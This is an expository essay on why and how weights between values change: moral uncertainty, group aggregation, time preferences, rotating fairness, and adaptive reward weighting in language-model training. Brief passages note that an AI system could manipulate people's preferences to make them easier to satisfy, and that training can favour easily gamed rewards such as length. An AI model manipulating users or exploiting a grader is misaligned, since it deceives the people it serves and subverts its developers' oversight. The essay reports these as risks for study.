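Suppose a person has equal credence in theories T and S, and expects to read a new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. She does not yet know which theory the argument will favor, and the choice she will face depends on that.

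| The news favours | Bold option: score on T, score on S | Safe option: score on T, score on S |
|---|---|---|
| T | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
| S | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

My Favourite Theory recommends the bold option in both cases, because whichever theory the news supports ranks that option higher. But this policy can also be assessed before the news arrives.

1. If T is true, the chance that the news will favour T is 60%, because (0.6 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6.
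2. The expected score of always being bold, supposing T is true, is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.
3. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 supposing S is true.
4. Always being safe scores 4 on either supposition.

The person's rule therefore commits her to a plan that is worse according to every theory she takes seriously. The calculation never compares a unit of T with a unit of S, so people who think such comparisons are meaningless cannot reject it for that reason.

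The Borda rule fails in the same way, as do range and variance normalisation if the person applies them to the options she faces. With only two options, each of these methods gives both theories the same gap between the options, so she always follows the theory in which she has more credence. A parliament that votes after the news would also choose the bold option. Bargaining with the worst score as its baseline would lead to the bold option with a probability of 60%, which raises the expected score to 3.64, still below 4.

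In the first case, the stakes depend on which theory the news supports, which may seem contrived. In Gustafsson's second case, a separate coin toss decides which theory would gain 1 and which would lose 5 if the agent departs from the safe option. The rules still lead to a worse plan, with an expected score of 5.3 on each theory instead of 6.

A person could escape the trap by choosing a complete plan at the start and sticking to it, or by normalising scores over every option in the sequence. Gustafsson objects that the person would then have to ignore new moral evidence, or let her choice depend on options she can no longer take. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors proposed a measure for variance based on the person's credences before she learned anything, which would also keep the scale fixed. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what she should do now depends on what she once expected to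 face, but any fixed scale does avoid the trap.

Under expected choice-worthiness, if one unit of T always equals one unit of S, the bold option has an expected score of 3.4 after either piece of news, and the person chooses the safe one. If a unit of S is instead worth three units of T, she is bold only when the news favours S, and her plan scores 2.8 on T and 4.6 on S. That plan does badly on T but better than the safe plan on S. A constant exchange rate can favour one theory heavily without ever making her choose a plan that is worse on every theory.

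Gustafsson still thinks the exchange rate is arbitrary, and he mentions that rationality might require certainty about morality, which would remove the need for a rate. He concludes that expected choice-worthiness might be the best approach available to anyone who remains uncertain. It protects against such plans only as long as the exchange rate stays the same.

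## When changing the weights makes choices inconsistent

An official may change her weights because the options differ from last time, new evidence has arrived, her values have changed, or one value has been outweighed so often that favoring it now seems fair. Changing the weights makes her choices inconsistent in some of these cases and is needed to keep them consistent in others.

### Scaling to the options at hand

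Methods such as variance normalisation measure the spread of scores over a set of options. Narrow normalisation uses only the options in the current decision, so it rescales every value for each decision. Broad normalisation uses all the options the person might ever face, so the scale stays the same across decisions. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take these terms from Sen.

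With narrow normalisation, adding a plan that nobody would choose can change which of two others ranks higher, as happened with plan G. On the original six plans, with equal weights, variance normalisation made free movement worth 63 lives and ranked D first. Adding a milder version of G, which confines everyone (0 on freedom) and causes 100 deaths (−100 on lives), raises the standard deviation for lives from 31.5 to 55.5 and barely changes the one for freedom. Free movement is then worth 112 lives, and A beats D by 2.56 to 1.80. An official who wanted A could therefore get it by having her staff add a disastrous plan to the options.

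Removing an option can have the same effect. In *Moral Uncertainty*, a manager called Jason is choosing among three applicants and is unsure which moral view is right.

| Jason's view | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 30% | Single mother, graduate, young man from a poor background |
| Non-consequentialism | 30% | Graduate, young man, single mother |
| Consequentialism | 40% | Young man, single mother, graduate |

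The Borda rule gives the young man a score of 0.2, the single mother 0 and the graduate −0.2, so the young man gets the job. If the single mother withdraws, the graduate gets it instead, because Jason has 60% credence in views that rank the graduate above the young man.

### How rescaling produces a cycle

Narrow normalisation loses the most information when there are only two options. If the options score a and b on a value, the range for that value is |a − b|, and each of the other five statistical methods gives half of that. Dividing by the scale therefore leaves the same gap between the options on every value, except where they score equally, so the decision becomes a weighted vote. Suppose an official gives lives 60% of the weight and freedom 40%, and her only options are to leave a city free or to confine it. She would have to confine it even if that saved only one person.

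Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow statistical method can produce a cycle. Their example uses three moral theories, but the same numbers work for three values. Suppose the authority is choosing a hospital site.

| Site | Low cost (weight 0.4) | Easy access (weight 0.3) | Room to expand (weight 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

1. Between X and Y, cost and room to expand favour Y, which wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
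2. Between Y and Z, cost and access favour Z, which wins by 0.7 to 0.3.
3. Between Z and X, only cost favours Z, so X wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

The authority therefore picks Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. If it used all three sites to set one scale and kept it, Z would total 1.1, Y 1.0 and X 0.9, so Z would always beat X. Excluding any plan that another plan beats on every value would stop plan G from affecting the result, but it would not prevent this cycle, because no site beats another on all three values.

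MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord know about these problems but tentatively prefer the narrow kind because it is easier to use. They doubt that cyclic choices expose anyone to a money pump, citing work by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. They also point out that such inconsistency rewards tactical voting in elections, but a moral theory cannot misreport its ranking. This reply is weaker for a public authority, whose staff can change the list of options without misreporting anything.

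Narrow normalisation also ignores how much is at stake, as with the epidemic that was ten times as deadly. MacAskill and his co-authors use the method only for theories with no common unit, but even then one theory's stakes can be compared across decisions. According to the value that counts lives, saving 70 matters more than saving one, and narrow normalisation discards that information.

### Scaling by updated beliefs

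Broad normalisation requires deciding how much each possible option counts. If this depends on the person's current beliefs about which options she will face, the weights on her values can change when those beliefs do. Suppose that in spring, the spread of lives at stake in the decisions an official expects to face makes free movement worth 63 lives. She plans to use D if this year's virus arrives, and spends her budget on quarantine supplies. In summer, scientists report that the viruses of later years will probably be twice as deadly. Plan A would still save 30 people this year and plan D 100, but the spread has doubled, so free movement is now worth 126 lives. She switches to A, and her supplies go to waste. If she had known in spring that the report was coming, she could have foreseen that she would abandon her plan.

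Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention this kind of problem in a footnote, and it is one reason they use a fixed prior, the beliefs she would have had before learning anything. But nobody can say where three weeks of confinement falls among all conceivable options. They reply that they are describing which choice is correct, not how to find it. A health authority does need a way to find it, and could approximate their approach by calculating the scale once from a fixed list, such as every plan it has considered in the past twenty years.

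The order of the calculation matters too. MacAskill and his co-authors discuss an example from Tarsney, simplified here to two options, X and Z. Someone has 4/9 credence in theory T, which scores X at 20 and Z at 0. The rest of her credence is in theory S, whose scores depend on a fact she is unsure of. She has 2/9 credence that S is true and gives the same scores as T, and 3/9 credence that S is true and scores X at 0 and Z at 20.

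1. On average, S scores X at 8 and Z at 12.
2. Normalisation stretches this gap of 4 to match T's gap of 20. S has more credence than T, so she chooses Z.
3. She then rules out the version of S that agrees with T. This leaves 4/7 credence in T and 3/7 in the version of S that favours Z, so she chooses X.

She has switched to X because she lost confidence in a view that favoured X. To avoid this, she can normalise the scores first and then average over theories and facts together. X then leads by 13.3 to 6.7 before the news and by 11.4 to 8.6 afterwards. The three philosophers tentatively adopt this solution.

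### Parties who disagree about the facts

All these cases support keeping the scale fixed, but *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that fixed weights can be inefficient when an agent serves people with different beliefs. In the paper's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

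Before they see the cake, Alice and Bob would both prefer a bet to an even split. If Alice gets the cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. The robot can carry out this bet by changing the weights.

1. It starts with a weight of 0.5 for each person.
2. If the cake is red, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the person gave to red, which leaves 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob.
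3. Giving the cake to Alice now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5. Splitting it scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5.
4. If the cake is green, the same calculation gives it to Bob.

No fixed weights can do this. The robot always gives Alice the whole cake if she has more than two-thirds of the weight, always gives it to Bob if she has less than one-third, and always splits it if her weight is between those limits. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two options tie, but however the robot breaks the tie, at least one person expects no more than 20.

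A policy is efficient if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. According to the theorem, an agent following an efficient policy must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the agent has since observed. This shift in weights does not always change the decision. If Alice had been 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, a red cake would move the weights to 0.3 and 0.2, and splitting it would still score higher, by 10 to 9.

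When the parties have the same beliefs, they assign the same probabilities and their relative weights don't change, as in Harsanyi's theorem. A single official applies one set of beliefs to all her values, so a failed forecast gives her no reason to move weight from lives to freedom.

The result assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It also assumes that efficiency judged by each party's own beliefs is worth having, which is doubtful. The economist Philippe Mongin objected to "spurious" unanimity, in which people agree on a choice only because both their beliefs and their values differ. If the true chance of a red cake is q, the bet gives Alice an expected 30q and Bob 30(1 − q). These add up to 30 whatever q is, while the split gives a total of 40. If red and green are equally likely, the bet leaves each of them with an expected 15 instead of 20.

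*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) therefore requires society to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the possible outcomes. With some further conditions, this leads to a rule that averages people's beliefs and adds up their range-normalised utilities. This rule splits the cake. In *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, Pivato counts only agreement that remains stable in the long run as people learn more, and shows that the planner must then be utilitarian. Alice and Bob's agreement ends as soon as they see the cake, so it doesn't count. Companies in a joint venture may reasonably bet their own money on differing forecasts, but a health authority should not let its residents' welfare depend on which of its advisers made the better forecast.

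### Values that discount the future differently

Weights may also have to change when values have different discount factors. A discount factor is the number that multiplies a result's worth for each period of delay. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

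| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

She plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the same table applies, so she plays again. She ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

A person's rankings can become inconsistent whenever she discounts two values at different rates. Let the values have weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. When she ranks tomorrow's options today, the effective weights are w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. If she ranks them afresh tomorrow, the weights are w₁ and w₂. The two rankings are guaranteed to agree only if these pairs of weights are proportional, which requires γ₁ = γ₂.

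Groups have the same problem. Jackson and Yariv proved in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) that if people's time preferences differ at all, every efficient and non-dictatorial way of combining their utilities is inconsistent over time. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) explains that averaging the present worth different people give to a delayed result creates a bias towards the present. Suppose two officials have an equal say and yearly discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. Together they value a result one year away at 0.7 of its present worth, so they would rather save 10 lives now than 12 next year (10 against 8.4). They would also rather save 12 lives in eleven years than 10 in ten years (1.89 against 1.75), but when the tenth year arrives, they will prefer to save the 10 immediately.

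*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) objects that Jackson and Yariv's result assumes constant weights. Pitis removes the inconsistency by letting the weights depend on history. After each period, the person multiplies each value's weight by its discount factor. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so she keeps to her plan and works.

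However, this rule eventually gives one value almost all the weight. After ten days, play has about 0.3% of the total, and its share keeps falling. The person's preferences on the first day determine all her later choices, even if she has since changed her mind. Pitis concludes that people should not stay strictly consistent over long periods. He proposes "historical discounting", in which each day's weights are a mixture of those carried over from the past (share η) and those the person would choose afresh (share 1 − η).

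He tests it on someone whose taste for constant play fades over ten days until she wants only an occasional day off. The last column gives the value of her choices by her first-day standards.

| Share carried over (η) | What she does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
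| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

When 98% of the weights carry over, the first day's plan loses almost nothing, and the person's later wishes still take effect eventually. The right share to carry over depends on how much past decisions should bind later ones, which the calculation cannot determine.

For choices about when a single good arrives, *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) offers a solution that keeps the weights fixed and averages dates instead of utilities. Suppose a vaccine is equally likely to arrive now or in ten years. The impatient official finds this as good as certain delivery in 1.0 years, and the patient one in 3.7 years. Averaging these dates, they jointly treat it as delivery in about 2.4 years. Delaying both possible arrival dates by a year adds a year to each of these figures,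 so no ranking reverses.

### Taking turns

People can also lose out because the same side wins every decision. In one example from *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), an AI system repeatedly leaves a university with suitable programmes off its lists. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024), Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith suggest that a system that cannot satisfy everyone at once might reflect different people's values at different times.

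In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly (2021) study rules that do this by changing weights. In each round, people approve one or more options, and the option whose supporters have the most total weight wins. Under Perpetual PAV, a person who has won n rounds has weight 1/(n + 1). Suppose two officials always approve confinement and a third always approves free movement. Confinement wins the first year by 2 to 1. This halves each winner's weight, so the second year is a tie at 1 to 1. If confinement wins the tie, free movement wins the third year by 1 to 2/3. Otherwise, confinement wins the third year. Either way, free movement gets one year in three, its supporter's proportional share.

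Unanimous decisions can nearly eliminate the extra weight this rule gives to people who have won less often. If Ann has won no rounds and Bob has won one, her weight is twice his. After ten decisions that please them both, their weights are 1/11 and 1/12, which are almost equal. Someone could therefore reduce Ann's advantage by filling the agenda with items that everyone supports. The rule also sets no limit on how many times in a row a person can lose. Another rule, Perpetual Reset, adds 1 to a person's weight after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win. With three voters, nobody loses more than three times in a row, but the shares are not always proportional. Perpetual Consensus gives proportional shares and limits losing streaks, and unanimous decisions don't affect its weights, but those weights are harder to calculate and explain.

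The result also depends on when one checks for fairness. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) considers scoring a history by its final state, its average or its worst moment. Suppose Ann and Bob each win two of four decisions. If they alternate, each has one win after two decisions. If Ann wins the first two, she has two and Bob has none. Klassen and colleagues multiply people's satisfaction, here their wins so far, at each check. Checking only at the end gives both histories 2 × 2 = 4. Checking after the second and fourth decisions gives 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 if they alternate and 2 × 0 × 2 × 2 = 0 if Ann wins the first two.

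Taking turns is harder to justify between one person's values than between people. Suppose that in three successive years confinement would save 80, 80 and 300 more lives than free movement. An official who values free movement at 63 lives would confine people every year. If she instead gives freedom a turn in the third year because it was neglected in the first two, 300 more people die, whereas a turn in the first year would have led to 80 more deaths. A rule based on past neglect cannot prevent this, because it depends only on past years. The friends choosing a weekly outing in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) likewise do not know what they will want in future weeks. Proportional rules can reduce total welfare for groups of people too, and *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) sets out to measure the loss. But people can claim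 fair treatment in return for that loss, and a value such as freedom has no such claim.

The official may still be right that a third year of confinement is worse than the first. In that case, her scores are wrong. If free movement after two years of confinement is worth 150 lives to her, the analyst should give free movement a higher score in the third year and can leave the weights unchanged.

### When to freeze, update or renegotiate

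If only the list of options has changed, the analyst should keep the exchange rate between the values fixed. The result depends on each weight divided by its scale, so when a scale changes from s to s′, the analyst should multiply the weight by s′/s. Adding the milder plan G raises the scale for lives from 31.5 to 55.5, so the analyst should multiply the weight on lives by 1.76 and reduce the weight on freedom by about 1%, which keeps plan D in first place.

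New evidence about the world should change the scores, and new evidence about morality should change the credences. Neither is a reason to change the exchange rate between two values or theories. A stable rate protects a person from Gustafsson's sequences, in which her choices add up to a plan that is worse according to every theory. Parties with different forecasts may agree in advance to shift weight towards whoever predicts better. Without such an agreement, shifting weight afterwards only rewards whoever happened to be right.

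If the person's values have changed, the analyst should ask for new weights, record the date and use them from then on. Where other people have relied on the old weights, a gradual change like historical discounting is fairer than a sudden one. The analyst should also ask what caused the change. Klassen and colleagues warn that less diverse preferences may be easier for an AI system to satisfy, which gives it an incentive to manipulate people. A system should therefore not be able to alter its own weights by changing what people want.

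If one group keeps losing, everyone should agree on a rule for taking turns before they know which decisions will matter most to them. They need a record of who has won, excluding unanimous decisions. They could also let a group postpone its turn when the stakes for everyone else are unusually high.

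## Weights that adapt during machine training

Developers often train an AI model on several rewards at once, and some methods adjust the weights on those rewards during training. In *DECOMPOSER*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn lists of musical notes into short programs that play them. One reward measured how faithfully the program reproduced the notes, and another how easy it was to read. With the first reward alone, the model could have succeeded by listing every note, which plays correctly but is useless to anyone who wants to edit the music.

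A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program scores each answer on every reward and adds up the weighted scores. It then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of reward k within the group, zₖ the answer's z-score on that reward, and σ the standard deviation of the totals. Then

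advantage = (w₁σ₁z₁ + w₂σ₂z₂ + …) / σ

The effective weight of reward k is therefore wₖσₖ, so with equal weights the reward with the largest spread has the most influence. In *ParetoSlider*, Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026) warn that such "loud" rewards can dominate the training of image models. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) found the same effect in a speech model. Without rescaling, the score for sound quality, which had the larger spread, improved faster than the score for similarity to the speaker's voice.

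### Running normalisation

An early remedy divides each reward by its recent spread. After each reward r, the program updates two moving averages:

m ← (1 − β)m + βr

v ← (1 − β)v + βr²

It then replaces r with (r − m)/√(v − m²). A smaller β gives older values more weight in the averages. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind used updates like these in Pop-Art, a 2016 method for programs that learn Atari games, whose scores differ enormously in size. Changing the scale would also change the network's existing predictions in the original units, so Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer to keep them the same.

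Running normalisation equalises the recent spreads of the rewards, which change as the model learns. Suppose a reward is 1 for a correctly formatted answer and 0 otherwise. If the model formats its answer correctly with probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

| Success rate | Standard deviation | Gap between success and failure after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 2 |
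| 99% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 32 |

A formatting error counts about 16 times as much at the end of training as at the start, although nobody decided that formatting matters more. Pop-Art's adjustment preserves the predictions, but it does not keep the relative weight of two rewards constant.

### Normalising each reward within a group

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) proposed converting the answers' scores on each reward into z-scores within their group before weighting and adding them. The method then normalises the sums across a whole batch of questions, so that the signal does not grow with the number of rewards. Without this last step, some training runs failed to converge.

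Suppose the model writes two answers, and each is scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If the first answer fails both and the second passes one, the total rewards are 0 and 1, and GRPO turns them into advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so passing both tests produces a stronger signal than passing one.

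With four answers, GDPO can also separate answers that have the same total.

| Answer | Right format | Correct | Total | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO puts the correct answer first because correctness had the smaller spread, since only one of the four answers was correct while two had the right format. If two answers had been correct and only one well formatted, GDPO would have put the well-formatted one first. Equalising spread therefore makes the gap between passing and failing widest on the test that divides the group least evenly, whether or not that test matters more.

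In another example from Liu and colleagues, three answers each have a total score of 1, because the first two pass one test and the third passes the other. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, as GRPO does, because the normalised scores on the two tests are exact opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues mistakenly write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that adding the rewards first always makes answers with the same total indistinguishable in training. This is a defect only if the total doesn't reflect how good an answer is. If a developer has already scaled the rewards by importance, answers with the same total are equally good, and training should treat them alike.

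### What the GDPO experiments found

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. For tool calling, in which a model uses outside software, they rewarded correct calls and correct format. For mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). For coding, they rewarded passing tests, staying within the length limit and avoiding program errors.

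| Task and model size | Result | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, 7 billion | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests coding, 7 billion | Tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
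| | Programs with errors | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but without that division the smaller tool-calling model never learned the format. Accuracy rose on most of the other mathematics tests, but on AIME both methods made responses shorter and somewhat less accurate. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% on AIME, although 86% of its responses were over the length limit.

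The length reward was also much easier to earn than the correctness reward. The smallest mathematics model earned nearly all of it within about 100 steps, while its accuracy temporarily fell. For the larger model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the length limit. Making only correct answers eligible for the length reward worked better. Under this condition, GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME with 12.3% of responses over the limit, compared with 53.3% and 29.2% for GRPO.

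### Later comparisons and criticisms

Some later work supports GDPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO made its model 2% more accurate on average than GRPO did. In *QueryAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a model to recommend shopping searches, GDPO's consistency score levelled off at about 0.12, compared with 0.06 for GRPO.

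Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage for GDPO over GRPO in *CorrGRPO*, where they trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards. GDPO's average pass rate across four benchmarks was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. Their own method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. It changes only the number that divides the developer's weighted sum, so the relative weights stay as the developer set them. The seven rewards already ran from 0 to 1, which may be why equalising them further with GDPO made so little difference.

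Other critics object that GDPO equalises reward terms that developers want to keep unequal. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) describe using 34 reward terms, 12 of them penalties for particular errors, to train a model that transcribes documents. They avoided normalising each term separately because doing so can give the penalties as much influence as the quality measures they protect. If only one answer in a group of 16 receives a penalty, its normalised score for that term is −3.75 whether the penalty was 0.1 or 100. A developer can reduce the penalty's influence with a weight applied after normalisation, but the penalty's original size no longer has any effect.

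*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI caregivers, lists as a limitation that GDPO treats safety as one of five normalised rewards. Gains on the other four can then offset a loss of safety, as in any weighted sum.

The evidence in *What Broke & Why* (2026) is weaker. Four variants of GDPO failed to beat a single reward that counted secondary goals only when the answer was correct. But one of the four crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so those results partly reflect engineering problems. *GD²PO* (2026) notes that GDPO still adds conflicting advantages together, and proposes a method for handling them. *GPDPO* (October 2026) also learns from the answers that this method filters out, which raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points.

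### A multiplier for each constraint

A developer can also set a limit and let a program find the weight that enforces it. Suppose a chatbot should be as helpful as possible while its average harm score c stays at or below a limit d. Training then maximises helpfulness − λ(c − d), and after each round the program updates the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − d))

The multiplier rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm drops below it. The constant η sets how fast the multiplier changes. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for language models, adjusts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in this way.

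The aim is to satisfy every constraint, however widely its scores vary. If training settles, the multiplier λ equals the extra helpfulness the model could gain, per unit, if the limit were relaxed slightly. The multiplier therefore depends on how hard the limit is to meet. If a model never gives out instructions for making weapons, the multiplier for that constraint is zero, however terrible a violation would be. Developers make the moral judgment when they choose the limit, d. If two limits cannot both be met, at least one multiplier keeps rising until helpfulness has almost no influence.

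Multipliers can also oscillate. Suppose the chatbot answers a share x of borderline requests. Each answer adds one unit of helpfulness and one of risk, and the limit on risk is 0.5. Training changes x at the rate 1 − λ, and the program changes λ at the rate x − 0.5.

1. Both stay still only at x = 0.5 and λ = 1.
2. Let y = x − 0.5 and m = λ − 1. Then y changes at the rate −m, and m at the rate y.
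3. The quantity y² + m² therefore changes at the rate −2ym + 2my = 0, so the pair moves around a circle and never reaches the centre.

If training starts at x = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the share of requests answered swings between 0.1 and 0.9. It averages 0.5, so the chatbot meets the limit on average but breaks it half the time. When x and λ move in separate steps of fixed size, the swings grow.

*JudgePanel* (2026) uses a related rule to train a small model as a judge. Each reward has a target, and its weight rises quickly when the average reward is below the target and falls slowly when it is above. The rule smooths these changes and keeps every weight within bounds. A weight that follows the present gap, rather than the sum of past gaps, can avoid endless swings. In the chatbot example, setting λ = 0.6 + 4(x − 0.5) makes x settle at 0.6, which is above the limit. An analyst who uses such a rule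 for a hard limit should therefore set the target somewhat stricter than the limit.

### Weights that follow the gradients

Rewards also stop improving at different times, so training with fixed weights may put effort into rewards where little remains to learn. Which reward levels off first depends on the task. Length levelled off first in Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, but on a tool-calling task in *SAW* (2026), correctness levelled off while format was still changing.

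In September 2025, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, proposed setting the weights from each reward's gradient. The gradient gⱼ is the direction in which small changes to the model raise reward j fastest, and its length shows how fast. The influence of reward i is

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

The quantity Iᵢ is the squared length of reward i's gradient, plus a term for each other reward that is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposing ones. The program multiplies weight wᵢ by e^(ηIᵢ/μ), where η sets the speed and a larger μ makes the changes smaller, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

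Lu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared their rule with three sets of fixed weights. The figures are averages over the best trade-offs that each GRPO training run reached.

| Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
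| Fixed, equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring conciseness and clarity | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Set by gradients | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

The gradient rule matched the best accuracy with answers at least 22% shorter. With another training algorithm, RLOO, its answers were again the shortest, but its accuracy was 0.820, compared with 0.830 for the best fixed weights. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Lu and colleagues found little benefit for two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose shorter answers were consistently less accurate. Moving effort between rewards helps when the model can improve on all of them, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy a shorter answer is worth.

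*APEX* (2026), from January 2026, combines this idea with normalisation. It first normalises each reward within a group, as GDPO does. It then multiplies three factors to get a priority for each reward:

- **Learning** is the length of the reward's gradient as a share of all the gradients' lengths.
- **Conflict** is 1 when the gradient opposes no other, and falls towards 0 as opposition increases.
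- **Need** is 1 plus the remaining gap to a reference score, as a share of that score.

The weights are proportional to e^priority. After adding the weighted rewards, the program normalises again, so that changing the weights does not also change the size of each training step.

The experiment used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which makes images from written descriptions. The baseline gave four rewards equal fixed weights, added them, and then normalised the total.

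| Model | Legible text | Human preference | Image quality | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

APEX did better than the fixed-weight baseline on three rewards and worse on legible text, which had dominated the baseline's training. The paper reports that APEX achieved 10.9 times the baseline's hypervolume. For a single model, hypervolume is the product of its scaled gains on the four rewards. This is the Nash product with gains measured from the untrained model, and it favours balanced gains. Adding the scaled gains instead gives APEX a much smaller lead, 0.41 to 0.37. Each method was run only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

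The adaptive weights in APEX probably stay close to equal. If one reward has 40% of the total gradient length and the other three have 20% each, with no conflict and no remaining need, the first gets a weight of 0.29 and the others get 0.24 each. Normalisation may therefore account for much of the improvement. In a test without it, the three rewards other than legible text stopped improving. However, the adaptive weights alone did better than fixed ones.

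### Noise, gaming and runaway weights

Every method that divides by a standard deviation amplifies noise when the deviation is close to zero. Suppose four answers are equally good, and a slightly unreliable grader scores them 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799. Normalisation turns these scores into 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22, which is as strong a signal as a real difference in quality would give. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO, the minimum error in the training signal is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, other things being equal.

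Dividing rewards by their spread can also cancel a weight the developer chose. If no answer in a group earns the main reward, only the secondary rewards vary, and the division removes any coefficient they share. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gave language-model agents an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. It varied the coefficient on that reward over a tenfold range, and training collapsed at every setting.

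A rule based only on spread doesn't distinguish real differences from an unreliable grader's noise. If nine-tenths of a reward's variance is noise, noise will also account for nine-tenths of its influence after normalisation. The same concern applies to *DVAO* (2026), which adjusts the weights according to each reward's variance. Easily gamed rewards cause a similar problem for gradient rules. If a grader simply gives longer answers higher scores, the model can quickly learn to write them, so the reward may have a large gradient and gain weight because it is easy to exploit.

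Influential rewards can also reinforce themselves under Lu and colleagues' rule. Suppose two gradients are at right angles, with lengths of 2 and 1, so their influences are 4 and 1. If these influences stay the same and η/μ is 0.1, the first weight is 20 times the second after ten steps. The unit matters again too, because doubling the first reward's scores would double its gradient and raise its influence to 16. The pass-or-fail rewards in their experiments avoided this problem because they all had the same range.

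### Floors, caps, slow updates and fixed references

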